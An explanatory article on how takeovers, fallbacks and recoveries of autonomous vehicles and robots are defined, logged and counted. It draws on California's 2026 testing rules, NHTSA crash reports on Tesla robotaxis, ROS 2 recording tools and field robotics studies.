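# Logging takeovers and failure recovery in autonomous robots and vehicles

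## What are takeovers, fallbacks and recoveries?

An autonomous robot or vehicle does a job, such as carrying passengers across a city or surveying the seabed, without a person controlling each movement. Eventually it meets a problem it cannot handle, such as a blocked street, a dead sensor, or ground its designers didn't plan for. It stops or carries on badly, and a person or a separate safety system intervenes. Takeover logging records these events and what happened before and after them.

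Two people can honestly count how often a machine needed help during the same day's driving and get different totals, because people use the same few words for different events. The exact definitions come mostly from road vehicles, and California has written a fairly full set of them into its regulations. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* in 2026 as the rulebook for companies testing these vehicles on public roads.

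### Who or what steps in

Intervention is the broadest term and means any act by a person or an automatic safety function that changes what the autonomous system does. A takeover is an intervention that takes control away from the autonomous system. Whether an intervention does this depends a good deal on who or what intervenes.

On a test vehicle, the person who takes over is often a safety driver. California's term is "test driver", meaning a suitably licensed person who sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and can take physical control at any moment. A remote driver does some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and gear-shifting in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant, also somewhere else, only advises the vehicle, which keeps driving itself. The assistant can give it information or a new goal, or alert it that it needs to come to a safe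 stop. In principle, remote driving is therefore a takeover, while remote assistance is only an intervention.

If nobody can solve the problem remotely, a technician has to travel to the machine. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents remote assistance largely as a way to avoid the cost and delay of that trip. Outsiders can intervene too. A passer-by may lift a small delivery robot over a kerb without its operator finding out. In California, emergency officials can change what vehicles do without anyone driving them manually. The officials send a message that marks out an area, and the company must then direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

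The remaining candidate is a safety layer, an automatic function, such as emergency braking, that overrides the main controller when the vehicle or robot is about to cross a limit. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, treats such systems in ordinary cars as momentary, so the person driving still counts as the driver when they act. By the same reasoning, a safety layer that briefly brakes to reduce an autonomous vehicle's speed has intervened, but one that shuts out the main controller and stops the vehicle has taken over.

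For highly automated vehicles, SAE International's 2021 edition counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system when that system does all of the driving. One company could therefore log hard braking as ordinary driving while another logs the same braking as an intervention, depending on whether the engineers built the braking function as a separate layer.

### Faults, errors and failures

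"Failure" has a stricter meaning in computer science than in everyday use. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

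A delivery robot might have a cracked connector on its laser range sensor. The crack is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the contact holds. When vibration opens the contact, obstacles disappear from the robot's internal map, which is an error. If the cameras still detect the obstacles, the robot drives on correctly and no failure occurs. If it drives into a bench, it has failed. A bystander would notice only the collision, so a record based on what people saw will miss every error that the robot compensated for.

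Two further points from Avizienis and colleagues make real logs harder to interpret. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the sensor team may correctly write "failure" where the vehicle team correctly writes "fault". A system can also fail while meeting its specification, because the specification may describe the job badly. For example, a vehicle programmed to wait behind any stationary object will wait behind a parked van for as long as the van stays there, even though every part of the vehicle is working.

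An outage is the period of incorrect service after a failure, and it ends when service is restored. Recovery means the steps that bring the machine back from a failure or a stop to its task. Avizienis and colleagues use "system recovery" more narrowly, for what a system does by itself, and class work that needs an outside agent as maintenance. But they also observe that repair looks like self-recovery if the system and its repairers are treated as one larger system. That wider boundary suits robots better, because a robotaxi service includes the people who rescue its cars, and a passenger stuck at the roadside cares about how long it takes to get the car moving, regardless of who does it.

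### Fallback and the safe stop

In California's rules, a fallback is a response to either a performance-relevant system failure or an exit from the operational design domain. A performance-relevant system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and time of day, for which engineers designed the system. A person who performs the fallback may either keep driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, but an automated system can only bring it to a safe stop.

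The formal name for that stop is a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition doesn't require the vehicle to be out of the way, so a car can reach a minimal risk condition in a live traffic lane, and somebody then has to get it moving again. Fallback ends when the vehicle has stopped or a person is driving. If the vehicle has stopped, recovery starts from there.

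FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, distinguishes the ability to drive from the ability to handle the fallback. A system at Level 3 on SAE's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), can do all of the driving inside its domain but may be unable to handle the fallback. California's deployment rules therefore define a "fallback-ready user", a person in the driver's seat who is able to drive and receptive to a request to intervene.

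One of Tesla's crashes in Austin, Texas, is an example of a fallback by the machine. A rear tyre punctured on uneven pavement, the car slowed to pull over, the tyre struck a kerb, and the automated system began a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition. In its account, Tesla does not mention anyone taking control. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* dates the puncture to December 2025, but Alvarez (2026) gives January 2026 in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*.

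### Logs, reports and exposure

A log is what the machine or its operator records, while a report is what the operator sends to someone else, usually because a rule requires it. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers both. It defines an on-board recorder that logs technical information about the vehicle's autonomous sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. A company that wants to deploy vehicles that can operate without a human fallback must also report to the department, sending its test miles, its collision reports, certain braking events and a summary of the past year's immobilizations (stops of a driverless vehicle that need manual intervention).

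A car that sits at a junction for ten minutes and then drives off generates plenty of log data but, if nothing hits it, no US federal crash report. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, requires named companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash did certain kinds of harm. A company has to file whether or not it has verified the facts, and file again if it learns more.

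To calculate a rate from a log or report, divide the number of events by the exposure, meaning the miles, hours or tasks over which the events were counted. Fortune (2026) compared 14 crashes in Tesla's Austin service with an estimated 800,000 miles driven, which gives about one crash per 57,000 miles. The mileage had to be estimated because NHTSA does not require companies to submit their fleet size or distance driven. NHTSA also does not adjust its crash counts for either.

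### One stop in Austin, five ways to count it

In July 2025, shortly after Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, one of its cars was stopped on the right side of a street and would not move forward. The safety monitor, a Tesla attendant riding in the car, asked the company's remote team for help. A remote operator "took over vehicle control and gradually increased vehicle speed", according to Tesla's filing, quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The operator steered towards the left side of the street, and the car mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. There were no passengers in the car. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries and did not go to hospital. Tesla at first redacted its crash descriptions. It later corrected its report to show that no airbag had deployed and no tow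 truck had come.

In the terms defined above, the service failed when the car stopped making progress. The call for help came next, but the takeover happened only when the remote operator began to drive, because that was when control passed. The operator was attempting a recovery, which ended when the car hit the fence.

It is harder to tell whether a fallback occurred, because Tesla's published account gives no reason for the stop. If the system had detected a malfunction and halted on purpose, the car had already completed its fallback and was in a minimal risk condition when the monitor called. If the software could not find a way forward, the car was stuck and there may have been no fallback at all. The two cases look the same from the pavement, so an investigator would need the internal log to tell them apart.

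An operator could log this episode as a stall, a help request, a takeover, a failed recovery or a crash. Logging each step separately would produce five entries instead of one for the whole episode. The choice matters more when adding up several episodes. The table below sorts four of the Austin crashes, as Electrek and Alvarez relay them, under the same five labels. "Stall" here means that a working car does not drive on.

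| Episode | Stall | Help request | Takeover | Failed recovery | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal fence, July 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction barricade, January 2026 | unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrical pole, January 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Punctured tyre, December 2025 or January 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the barricade case, the car was still moving when the monitor asked for help with navigation but had stopped by the time the remote operator took control, so whether it stalled is debatable. In the pole case, the car came to a blocked alley, began to reverse without help and backed into the pole at 1 mph. This was a failed recovery without a takeover, so a log that records only takeovers would omit it.

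Every episode has an entry in the crash column because all four come from a file of crashes. If a remote operator moved a stuck car back into traffic without hitting anything, that rescue would not be in the file. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as expected from a file that contains only crashes. Calculating the risk of a remote rescue would require dividing the number of crashes by the total number of rescues, which Tesla does not publish.

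Even a search of the crash file depends on how the company filled in the form. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the data fields in an earlier version of the file, has an entry for the person responsible for any part of the driving at the time of the incident, with "remote" among the possible answers. The Austin operator seems to fit that definition. But Electrek found that Tesla first used the "remote" answer in its filing on a crash in Houston in May 2026, in which a remote operator steered a car into a tree stump. A search for remote operators will therefore miss the Austin crash.

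### What people do with the records

The best label depends on what the record is for. Someone judging reliability wants a label that stays the same from month to month and an exposure figure to divide by. For that purpose, the stall is probably the most informative entry in the Austin episode because it reflects what the automated system could not do, while the collision also reflects how well a person drove remotely.

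Investigators of a single event need to know the sequence: what the car detected, when control passed, what the remote operator could see on the screen and how long the commands took to arrive. A count of events is little help to them. NHTSA uses its crash reports partly to prompt such investigations. A report that raises a safety concern can lead to an investigation and, if the agency finds a defect, to the vehicles being removed or repaired.

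To improve recoveries, engineers need to know what caused each failure and how each recovery turned out, including the successful ones. Avizienis and colleagues describe the general method as recording faults in finished products and then changing the development process to eliminate their causes. In the Austin case, engineers would need to find out why the car would not move and compare the drive into the fence with successful remote rescues. Records of those rescues would have to come from Tesla's own logs, because the company has nothing to report to NHTSA when a rescue doesn't involve a crash.

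## What should the record of one event contain?

To compare a failed rescue with successful ones, engineers need the same facts about each. The table below lists eleven such facts for an invented event in which a delivery robot stops in front of rubbish bags on a pavement and a remote driver steers it round them.

| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did each step happen? | Stopped 14:02:10; asked for help 14:02:40; driver took control 14:03:05; driver handed back control 14:03:27; delivered 14:11:00 |
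| Place | Was the robot inside its operational design domain, and does it often get stuck here? | Mill Road, north pavement, with coordinates |
| Software version | Which system failed, and is it still in use? | Planner 4.2, map of 3 May |
| Task | What was the robot trying to do? | Deliver a parcel |
| Control | Who was driving at each moment? | System, remote driver, system |
| Trigger | Why did control change? | Planner had no path for 30 seconds |
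| Proposed action | What would the system have done by itself? | Keep waiting |
| Executed action | What did the robot do? | Reversed 1 m, passed the bags on the left |
| Outcome | Did the robot finish the task, and did it have help? | Delivered, with help |
| Time to recovery | How long was the robot out of service? | 77 seconds |
| Classified by | Whose judgement are the trigger and the outcome? | Trigger: software. Outcome: remote driver, no review |

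The robot was driving itself again 77 seconds after it stopped, 47 seconds after the request for help, and 22 seconds after the driver took control. A customer waiting for the parcel cares about the 77 seconds, while a manager deciding how many remote drivers to hire needs the 22. It is better to store the time of each step than a single duration, because anyone can calculate the durations later.

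The version field needs more than a release number. Several versions of a policy (the learned software that chooses actions) can coexist in one fleet, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that act on learned models. Each episode therefore has to identify the policy that was running, and each robot has to report its active configuration, including the controller conventions and safety filters around the policy. Without the configuration, engineers could reload the right policy and still fail to reproduce the problem.

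### Who had control

Gao and colleagues also propose a way to record control, using the example of a robot arm that reaches for a mug by itself and misses. An operator takes over remotely and corrects the motion, then the arm resumes by itself and completes the task. The record keeps the autonomous, intervention and resumed segments separate. It also includes what triggered the takeover, the action the policy proposed, the action the arm executed, and the outcome. In a log with only one column for actions, the operator's correction would look like the policy's action.

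According to the survey, a task that the robot finishes after receiving help counts as assisted, even if the robot completes the final segment by itself, and evaluators should report assisted successes separately. Otherwise, someone who looked only at the end of the mug episode would see a robot completing its task alone.

An operator can help without taking control. If the operator had pushed the mug towards the gripper by hand, the policy would have kept control throughout, and the log would contain one unbroken autonomous segment. Gao and colleagues distinguish this kind of help from teleoperation, but the three segments have no obvious place for it. A separate entry for interventions without a takeover would cover it.

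The control field can be as simple as a row of digits. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses a 1 for each time step at which a human supplied the action and a 0 for every other step. *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots that handle objects, calculates three quantities from a row of this kind, after some filtering of the takeovers. The number of takeovers in an episode is

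K = h₀ + Σ (1 − hₜ₋₁) hₜ

where hₜ is the digit at step t and the sum runs over every step after the first. A term in the sum equals 1 only where a 0 turns into a 1, so the formula counts the starts of takeovers. The h₀ covers an episode that begins under human control. The intervention fraction is the number of 1s divided by the number of frames that the annotations cover, and the total takeover duration is the number of 1s divided by the frame rate. With one digit per second, for example, the row 0011100100 contains two takeovers. They last four seconds altogether and fill 40% of the episode.

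The record should include the reason control changed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists several roles for the person involved, such as taking control to prevent harm, correcting an action so that the robot can learn from it, judging an outcome, or approving a change to the system. If the record doesn't separate these roles, a company can count the same intervention as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy. The reason also determines what a robot could later learn from the segment, since moving a cup to keep it from breaking is a poor demonstration of how to wash it.

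### How it ended, and who decided that

Often nobody can know what would have happened without the intervention. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such episodes as unresolved and gives a range for the accident rate. Suppose 500 episodes include 4 known accidents and 8 episodes that an operator cut short. Without the interventions, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.8% (4 in 500) to 2.4% (12 in 500). Calling the eight interventions "precautionary" does not narrow the range, because the label doesn't establish that the robot would have been safe. The outcome field therefore needs an "unresolved" option.

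Recording the policy's proposed action helps a little in judging whether the operator was right to take over. If the policy was still commanding full speed towards a bench at that moment, the operator was probably right. But once the operator has steered away, the policy is responding to a situation the operator created, so its proposals are less and less useful for judging what it would have done alone.

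The record should include failed rescues too. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a collection of human takeovers of a simulated robot arm, logs the reason each recovery attempt ended. People made 2,799 attempts to recover from 240 training failures, and the dataset includes 2,400 accepted recoveries, ten for each failure. Someone who saw only the accepted recoveries might conclude that people always succeed. However, the other 399 attempts may not all be human errors. When *FailPoint-X* calculates human success, it counts successes that the researchers discarded and excludes attempts with faults in the simulated physics.

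*FailPoint-X* also shows why it is worth recording who classified an event. Every takeover in the dataset was checked for task success and data integrity, but no reviewer replayed any of them. That is reasonable for a large simulated dataset, where the software has direct access to the state of the objects, but such checks would be a weaker basis for deciding why a delivery robot got stuck in a street.

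Notes from the field are harder to use. *Robotic Journaling* (Ho, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) examines 536 pages of logs from 151 days of tests, in which a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory operated robots in mines, caves and tunnels. Different operators documented events differently, so the researchers had to meet with them repeatedly to agree on a shared codebook of terms and shorthand. Even in the paper's short sample of the log, it is unclear who did what. The sample lists a robot-status warning under "Operator Alpha", and then a note about trying to reset the robot through the user interface under "Husky1", which is a robot. The record needs separate columns for who acted and who wrote the entry.

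Blame is another reason to record who judged the cause of a failure. One theme Ho and colleagues found in the logs was that operators bore responsibility for failures that had technical origins. An operator in that position has an interest in which cause is recorded.

Gao and colleagues also want each record to have an integrity label, separate from its outcome and control labels. A dropped cup and a frozen camera can both make an episode unsuccessful, but only the drop gives useful information about handling cups. Excluding the frozen-camera episode makes sense for training data, which is their concern, but a count of takeovers should include it because the frozen camera may be the reason the robot needed help.

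### What a safety layer has to log

A safety layer can intervene many times a second, so the system has to log its interventions automatically. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects an unsafe command or substitutes another one, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. For both, the log needs the original command, the replacement, and the limit that triggered the change. If the log contains only the commands that reached the motors, readers can't tell a controller that keeps steering at a wall from one that stays clear of it.

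The entry for the limit should include the limit's value and the measurement that crossed it, such as "minimum distance 0.50 m, measured 0.46 m". With both numbers, an engineer can tell whether the hazard was real or the limit was too cautious. *Towards Safe World Models* also asks developers to report which states count as safe, how much authority the layer has, its maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. These details describe the layer rather than the event, so storing them once per software version is enough.

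A safety filter can replace thousands of an operator's commands in one set of trials. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator wearing a headset steers a humanoid robot towards an electrical switch, while a filter stops the robot from approaching another switch that it must not touch. The filter modified the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles in one layout and in 26.78% in the other. In a pooled set of 22,516 cycles, the filter let the nominal command through 71.4% of the time and used one of two kinds of replacement in the rest, which amounts to more than 6,400 replaced commands. The pooled share of replacements is higher than the share of modified commands in either layout, presumably because the paper counts the two over different sets of cycles. A log should therefore also mark which cycles were eligible.

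The same experiment suggests several further entries:

- **Measured motion.** The robot's joint encoders recorded 20 samples below 50 mm, all at the start of a return movement. The paper attributes this to lag between the command and the measured position, which a log of commands alone would miss.
- **The map.** In one test the filter received either an outdated map or the new position of a panel that had moved. Its decisions could look consistent in both cases, so an investigator would need to know which map it had.
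- **The end of a stop.** The paper lists as a weakness that a hold, in which the filter stops the motion, has no timeout or automatic recovery. The log should give the start and end of each hold and what ended it, because a hold that never ends is a stall.
- **The delay.** Filtering and sending a command took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average, but 22.2 at worst. An average would hide that.

### Recording the moments before the trigger

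All of these fields depend on the machine having recorded the event. It can record continuously, or keep recent data in a rolling buffer and save it when something goes wrong. ROS 2, a common open-source framework for robot software, supports both. Its programs exchange messages on named channels called topics, such as one for camera images and another for wheel commands. The tool described in ROS 2's *Rosbag2* records these messages in files with timestamps.

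Continuous recording uses a lot of storage. A robot that produces 10 MB of data per second would fill 36 GB in an hour. According to the ROS Index page for *rosbag_snapshot*, an older tool, limited disk space makes constant recording impractical. The page compares the tool's rolling buffer to a dash cam.

In snapshot mode, the newer recorder keeps recent messages in memory and overwrites the oldest as new ones arrive. When a person or program requests a snapshot, the recorder writes the whole buffer to disk. The user can limit the buffer by duration, size or both. One documented example sets limits of 10 seconds and 50 MB. If messages arrived at 10 MB per second, that buffer would hold only five seconds of them, half of what the user might expect.

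Default recording windows vary widely. The older tool keeps 30 seconds per topic, according to its source code on ROS's documentation site. An example in selfpatch's documentation for a ROS 2 fault manager saves five seconds before a confirmed fault and one second after. Recorders required by law have their own windows.

Five seconds beforehand may be enough to see a collision develop, but it is too short for the delivery robot in the table. Its software waits 30 seconds before reporting that it has no path, so the buffer would show only a stationary robot and not its arrival at the rubbish bags, which explains the problem. One second afterwards is also too short, because the remote driver takes control 25 seconds after the request for help. A sensible compromise is to record small items continuously, such as commands, control changes and software versions, and use the buffer for bulky camera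 and laser data.

A snapshot can also miss information that the robot published long before the event. Some robots publish their map only once, at the start, so a snapshot might contain all of the laser readings but no map to place them on. ROS 2's recorder has an option to retain the latest message on such topics and insert it at the beginning of each snapshot.

A buffer in memory can be lost in a power failure, which may be the event engineers want to investigate. Writing to disk as the data arrives is safer. Foxglove's *Introducing the MCAP file format* describes a format that ROS 2's recorder can use. Software only adds to the end of an MCAP file, so a partly written file can be recovered after a crash or power failure. luke-alloy (2025), a contributor to the ROS 2 recorder, proposed combining the two approaches by recording to disk continuously and deleting the oldest files once the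 recording exceeds a chosen number of files, size or duration.

Engineers need to be able to find the event in a long recording. MCAP's specification lets software group messages into chunks and index them, so that engineers can look up messages by time or topic. A search of the index may miss messages outside the chunks. MCAP's own compression keeps the file indexable, but the ROS 2 recorder's general compression does not.

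Kaitai's *MCAP*, a technical description of the format, defines times as nanoseconds since a starting point that the user has to know, such as the standard Unix date or the moment the robot booted. If two files use different starting points, an investigator has to convert their times before comparing them. Each message also has two times, one for when a program published it and one for when the recorder logged it, and the order of events can depend on which one the investigator uses.

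Suppose a robot's planner orders a stop at 10.0 seconds, but the message reaches the recorder at 10.3. The operator takes over at 10.1, and the message reporting this arrives at 10.2. ROS 2 plays messages back in the order they arrived by default, so the stop looks like a reaction to the takeover. Sorting by publication time would fix this, but only if the clocks on the robot and the operator's computer are synchronized. Messages can also be lost before they are recorded. ROS 2's recorder publishes statistics on lost messages once a second by default, which helps engineers tell whether a gap in the recording means that the robot sent nothing or that messages were lost.

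### When several commands count as one intervention

People often give a robot several commands to get it out of one difficulty. Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) had to decide how to count these commands in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*. They sent four-legged ANYmal robots to map and measure trees in forests in Finland, the UK and Switzerland, in 16 missions over five campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024. A robot operator planned and supervised each mission. A safety operator followed the robot with a remote controller and overruled it when necessary, for example to prevent a collision or get it out of a dead end.

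Mattamala and colleagues write that, in principle, every action by the safety operator should count as an intervention. But the commands were sparse and operators reacted differently, so they merged all safety commands "within 10 s time windows" into single interventions. Their results add up to 67 interventions over 2 hours 50 minutes and about 4.1 km of walking. Three missions had none, and the most in a single mission was ten. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds or covered less than 5 m. The safety operators mainly helped when the robot couldn't find a path or its replanning made little progress.

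The robots walked by themselves for more than 80% of the distance and 90% of the time, but only three of the 16 missions were unassisted by Gao and colleagues' rule. Each result is of little use without the other. The label "assisted" doesn't distinguish one brief intervention from an hour of remote driving, and a high autonomous percentage may not show that the robot would have failed to finish alone. In one of the Finnish missions, the robot sank into a bog and couldn't finish even with help.

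For each mission, the researchers calculated the mean distance between interventions (MDBI) and the mean time between interventions (MTBI):

MDBI = (1/N) Σ dᵢ  and  MTBI = (1/N) Σ tᵢ

Here dᵢ and tᵢ are the length and duration of each stretch that the robot walked by itself, and N is the number of those stretches, not the number of interventions. In the first Finnish mission, two interventions divided the walk into three autonomous stretches averaging 84.8 m. Dividing the mission's 270.3 m by its two interventions would have given 135 m. A mission without interventions counts as one long stretch, even though nobody knows how much further the robot could have gone. The results range from 15.8 m to 233.6 m, but the sensors, software, season and terrain changed between campaigns, so they don't show a clear trend.

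One of the Swiss results is inconsistent. One intervention should divide the run into two autonomous stretches. With a mean length of 78.6 m, they would total 157.2 m, but the robot walked only 140.2 m. A published list of the segments would let readers find out why.

The results list only merged interventions, so they don't show how much difference the 10-second rule made. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a safety operator gives commands at 0, 4, 9, 25, 31 and 90 seconds, leaving gaps of 4, 5, 16, 6 and 59 seconds.

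| Rule | Groups of commands | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 0 / 4 / 9 / 25 / 31 / 90 | 6 |
| Fixed windows of 10 seconds | 0, 4, 9 / 25 / 31 / 90 | 4 |
| Merge gaps of up to 10 seconds | 0, 4, 9 / 25, 31 / 90 | 3 |
| Merge gaps of up to 60 seconds | 0, 4, 9, 25, 31, 90 | 1 |

The forest study's wording could mean either of the two 10-second rules. The rules give different results for the commands at 25 and 31 seconds, which are only six seconds apart but fall into different windows (20 to 30 seconds and 30 to 40 seconds).

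The table treats commands as instantaneous, but real commands take time. If the command at 9 seconds lasts until 17, the next command starts eight seconds after it ends. A rule that merges commands up to 10 seconds apart, measured from the end of one to the start of the next, would then produce two interventions instead of three.

Merging commands separated by a short gap seems reasonable when an operator taps the controls several times to get the robot round one bush. A 60-second gap could merge that bush with a separate problem further along the path, and would count up to a minute of autonomous walking as part of the intervention. The right gap depends on the robot's speed and how its operators work. Any rate computed from the count will depend on this choice, so the merging rule should accompany the count. The log should keep every command with its start and end times, because nobody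 can reconstruct the individual commands from a merged count.

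## How did California count takeovers, and why did it drop disengagement reports?

In 2014, California first defined which takeovers all companies testing autonomous vehicles had to count. Its testing rules required them to report disengagements, meaning certain switches out of autonomous mode during a test drive. In April 2025, the state's DMV proposed expanding these reports, which were by then annual. A year later, it replaced them with four narrower reports.

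### What counted as a disengagement

The old definition appears in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 8 June 2026. A disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode in any of these situations:

- The vehicle or a person detected a failure of the autonomous technology.
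- Safe operation required the test driver to switch off the autonomous mode and take manual control immediately.
- In a driverless vehicle, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

Under this wording, a driver taking the wheel at the end of a shift was not reportable. Advice from a company's remote assistant to a car that kept driving itself was not reportable either, because the autonomous mode stayed on. A driverless car stuck at a junction with its autonomous mode still running was arguably outside the definition too, no matter how long it was stuck.

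Whether safety "required" a takeover is largely a matter of judgement. If a cyclist wobbles and the test driver takes over, safety required the takeover only if the car would have responded badly, and the takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done.

Other accounts describe the rule more broadly. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, described the first testing rules as covering any situation in which the technology disengages during operation. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) similarly says that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

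These readings can produce very different figures from the same driving. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles, and each company's drivers take over 40 times: 5 times because something failed, 10 times because safety required it, and 25 times out of caution or routine. If one company reports every takeover, it has one disengagement per 2,500 miles. If the other follows the Assembly's wording, it reports only 15, or one per 6,667 miles, and looks more than twice as good.

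The annual report gave the number of miles driven in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode had to be disengaged. It covered only vehicles being tested. Companies needed a deployment permit to charge passengers, and driving under that permit produced no disengagement reports. The state's best-known count of robotaxi problems therefore largely left out the most heavily used robotaxis. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

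The last reporting year ran from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. Companies with testing permits logged more than 9 million test miles that year, 4.192 million of them driverless. By the time of the hearing, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had received permits to test without one.

### What the 2025 proposal would have added

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and made its formal proposal on 25 April 2025. The proposal would have expanded disengagement reporting and added new reports on immobilizations and hard braking.

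Manufacturers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates and local transport agencies attended a public hearing in San Francisco that June, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The industry was united against expanding disengagement reports, arguing that other measures were more directly related to safety.

The draft rules for deployed vehicles already defined a performance-relevant system failure. Commenters urged DMV to use the same measure for test vehicles instead of disengagements, partly to avoid reporting large numbers of routine switch-offs, and DMV agreed.

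Several other requirements disappeared or shrank between the proposal and the final text:

- **Causes of hard braking.** Companies would have had to describe every factor that contributed to each braking event, and what they had done about it. DMV dropped this because people would have had to collect and review the information by hand.
- **Retrieval plans.** A company applying to test without a driver would have had to state its response times for retrieving stopped vehicles, where its retrieval staff were and how many it had. Commenters objected that these details change with operational needs.
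- **Stalls with a test driver on board.** DMV narrowed immobilizations to vehicles operating in a driverless configuration.

The DMV kept the power to request details of particular events. Losing the retrieval plans probably matters least, since the final rules require companies to report how long stuck vehicles waited, which is more useful than a promised response time. The narrower definition of immobilization is a bigger loss because companies have to test with a driver before testing without one, so a car that keeps getting stuck is likely to do so first with a driver inside.

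### The four reports in the 2026 rules

The California DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table summarizes the monthly reports that the adopted version of Article 3.7 requires companies to file while testing.

| Report | What the company counts | Who files | Main details |
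|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers and fallbacks by a test driver in response to a performance-relevant system failure | Companies testing with a driver | Time, place, cause |
| Immobilizations | Driverless vehicles stuck in an active travel lane until someone retrieves or drives them | Companies testing without a driver | Time, place, vehicle, minutes stopped, how the vehicle was moved |
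| Hard braking | Braking by the automated system above a set threshold, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Both | Time, place, vehicle, object, distance, closing speed, braking rate |
| Miles travelled | Miles in autonomous mode on public roads | Both | Miles for each vehicle, separated by type of permit |

The braking report is due by the 30th of the following month and the others by the first business day on or after the 15th. A company with nothing to report has to say so, so that DMV can tell a month without failures from a missing file. Companies also have to send DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA.

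The new rules cover more of commercial service than the old ones did. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies with deployment permits must file all of these reports except the one on braking. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that what they file also depends on whether the vehicle needs a driver. Deployment applications differ in the same way. A company applying to deploy a Level 3 system, which may need a person to handle the fallback, submits its system failures from the past 12 months, while an applicant with a Level 4 or 5 system submits its immobilizations.

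### System failures

A takeover belongs in the system-failure report only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction in the automated driving system or another part of the vehicle. The malfunction must prevent reliable automated driving "on a sustained basis". The definition also includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

These phrases can lead to different conclusions about the same event. A test car might misjudge the gap in front of an oncoming lorry and start to turn left, forcing the driver to brake, and then drive perfectly for the rest of the day. One company might decide that nothing malfunctioned, because every component worked and the software did what its engineers had built it to do, while another might decide that the car's performance was degraded during the turn. As Avizienis and colleagues pointed out, a system can fail while meeting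 its specification, and the new rule doesn't settle whether such a failure counts as a malfunction.

The list of causes favours the broader reading. Companies have to choose from these categories:

- a type of software issue
- a type of hardware issue
- the actions of other road users
- weather
- road surface or traffic conditions
- construction
- loss of communication
- other emergencies
- collisions

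Offering "construction" or "actions of other road users" as causes would be odd if only broken equipment counted. But the DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the report is about system reliability and "safety-critical failures", and a company that wanted a low count could rely on that.

The rule does require a company to report a system failure even if its simulations predict that the car would have avoided a collision without the takeover.

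The company also gives the date, time and coordinates, and explains the circumstances in language a non-technical person can understand. The coordinates have four decimal places, so they locate an event to within about 11 metres from north to south, which is enough to identify a junction but not a lane.

The required fields don't include the vehicle's identity, its software version or how long the driver kept control. The mileage report gives a figure for each vehicle, but readers can't match failures to individual vehicles. They can calculate a failure rate for the company's drivered fleet but can't tell whether one faulty car produced most of the failures. The DMV can request more information, including sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the event.

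There is also no rule for counting several takeovers as one. The company has to report "each instance", but if a driver takes over, lets go and takes over again four seconds later, that could count as one instance or two. California could easily have copied the forest researchers' 10-second rule.

### Immobilizations

An immobilization occurs when a vehicle operating in a driverless configuration stops in an active travel lane on a public road and cannot continue driving. Someone must also need to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. There is no minimum duration, so a three-minute stop counts if a technician has to drive the car away. A car that continues by itself after 40 minutes has not been immobilized under this definition.

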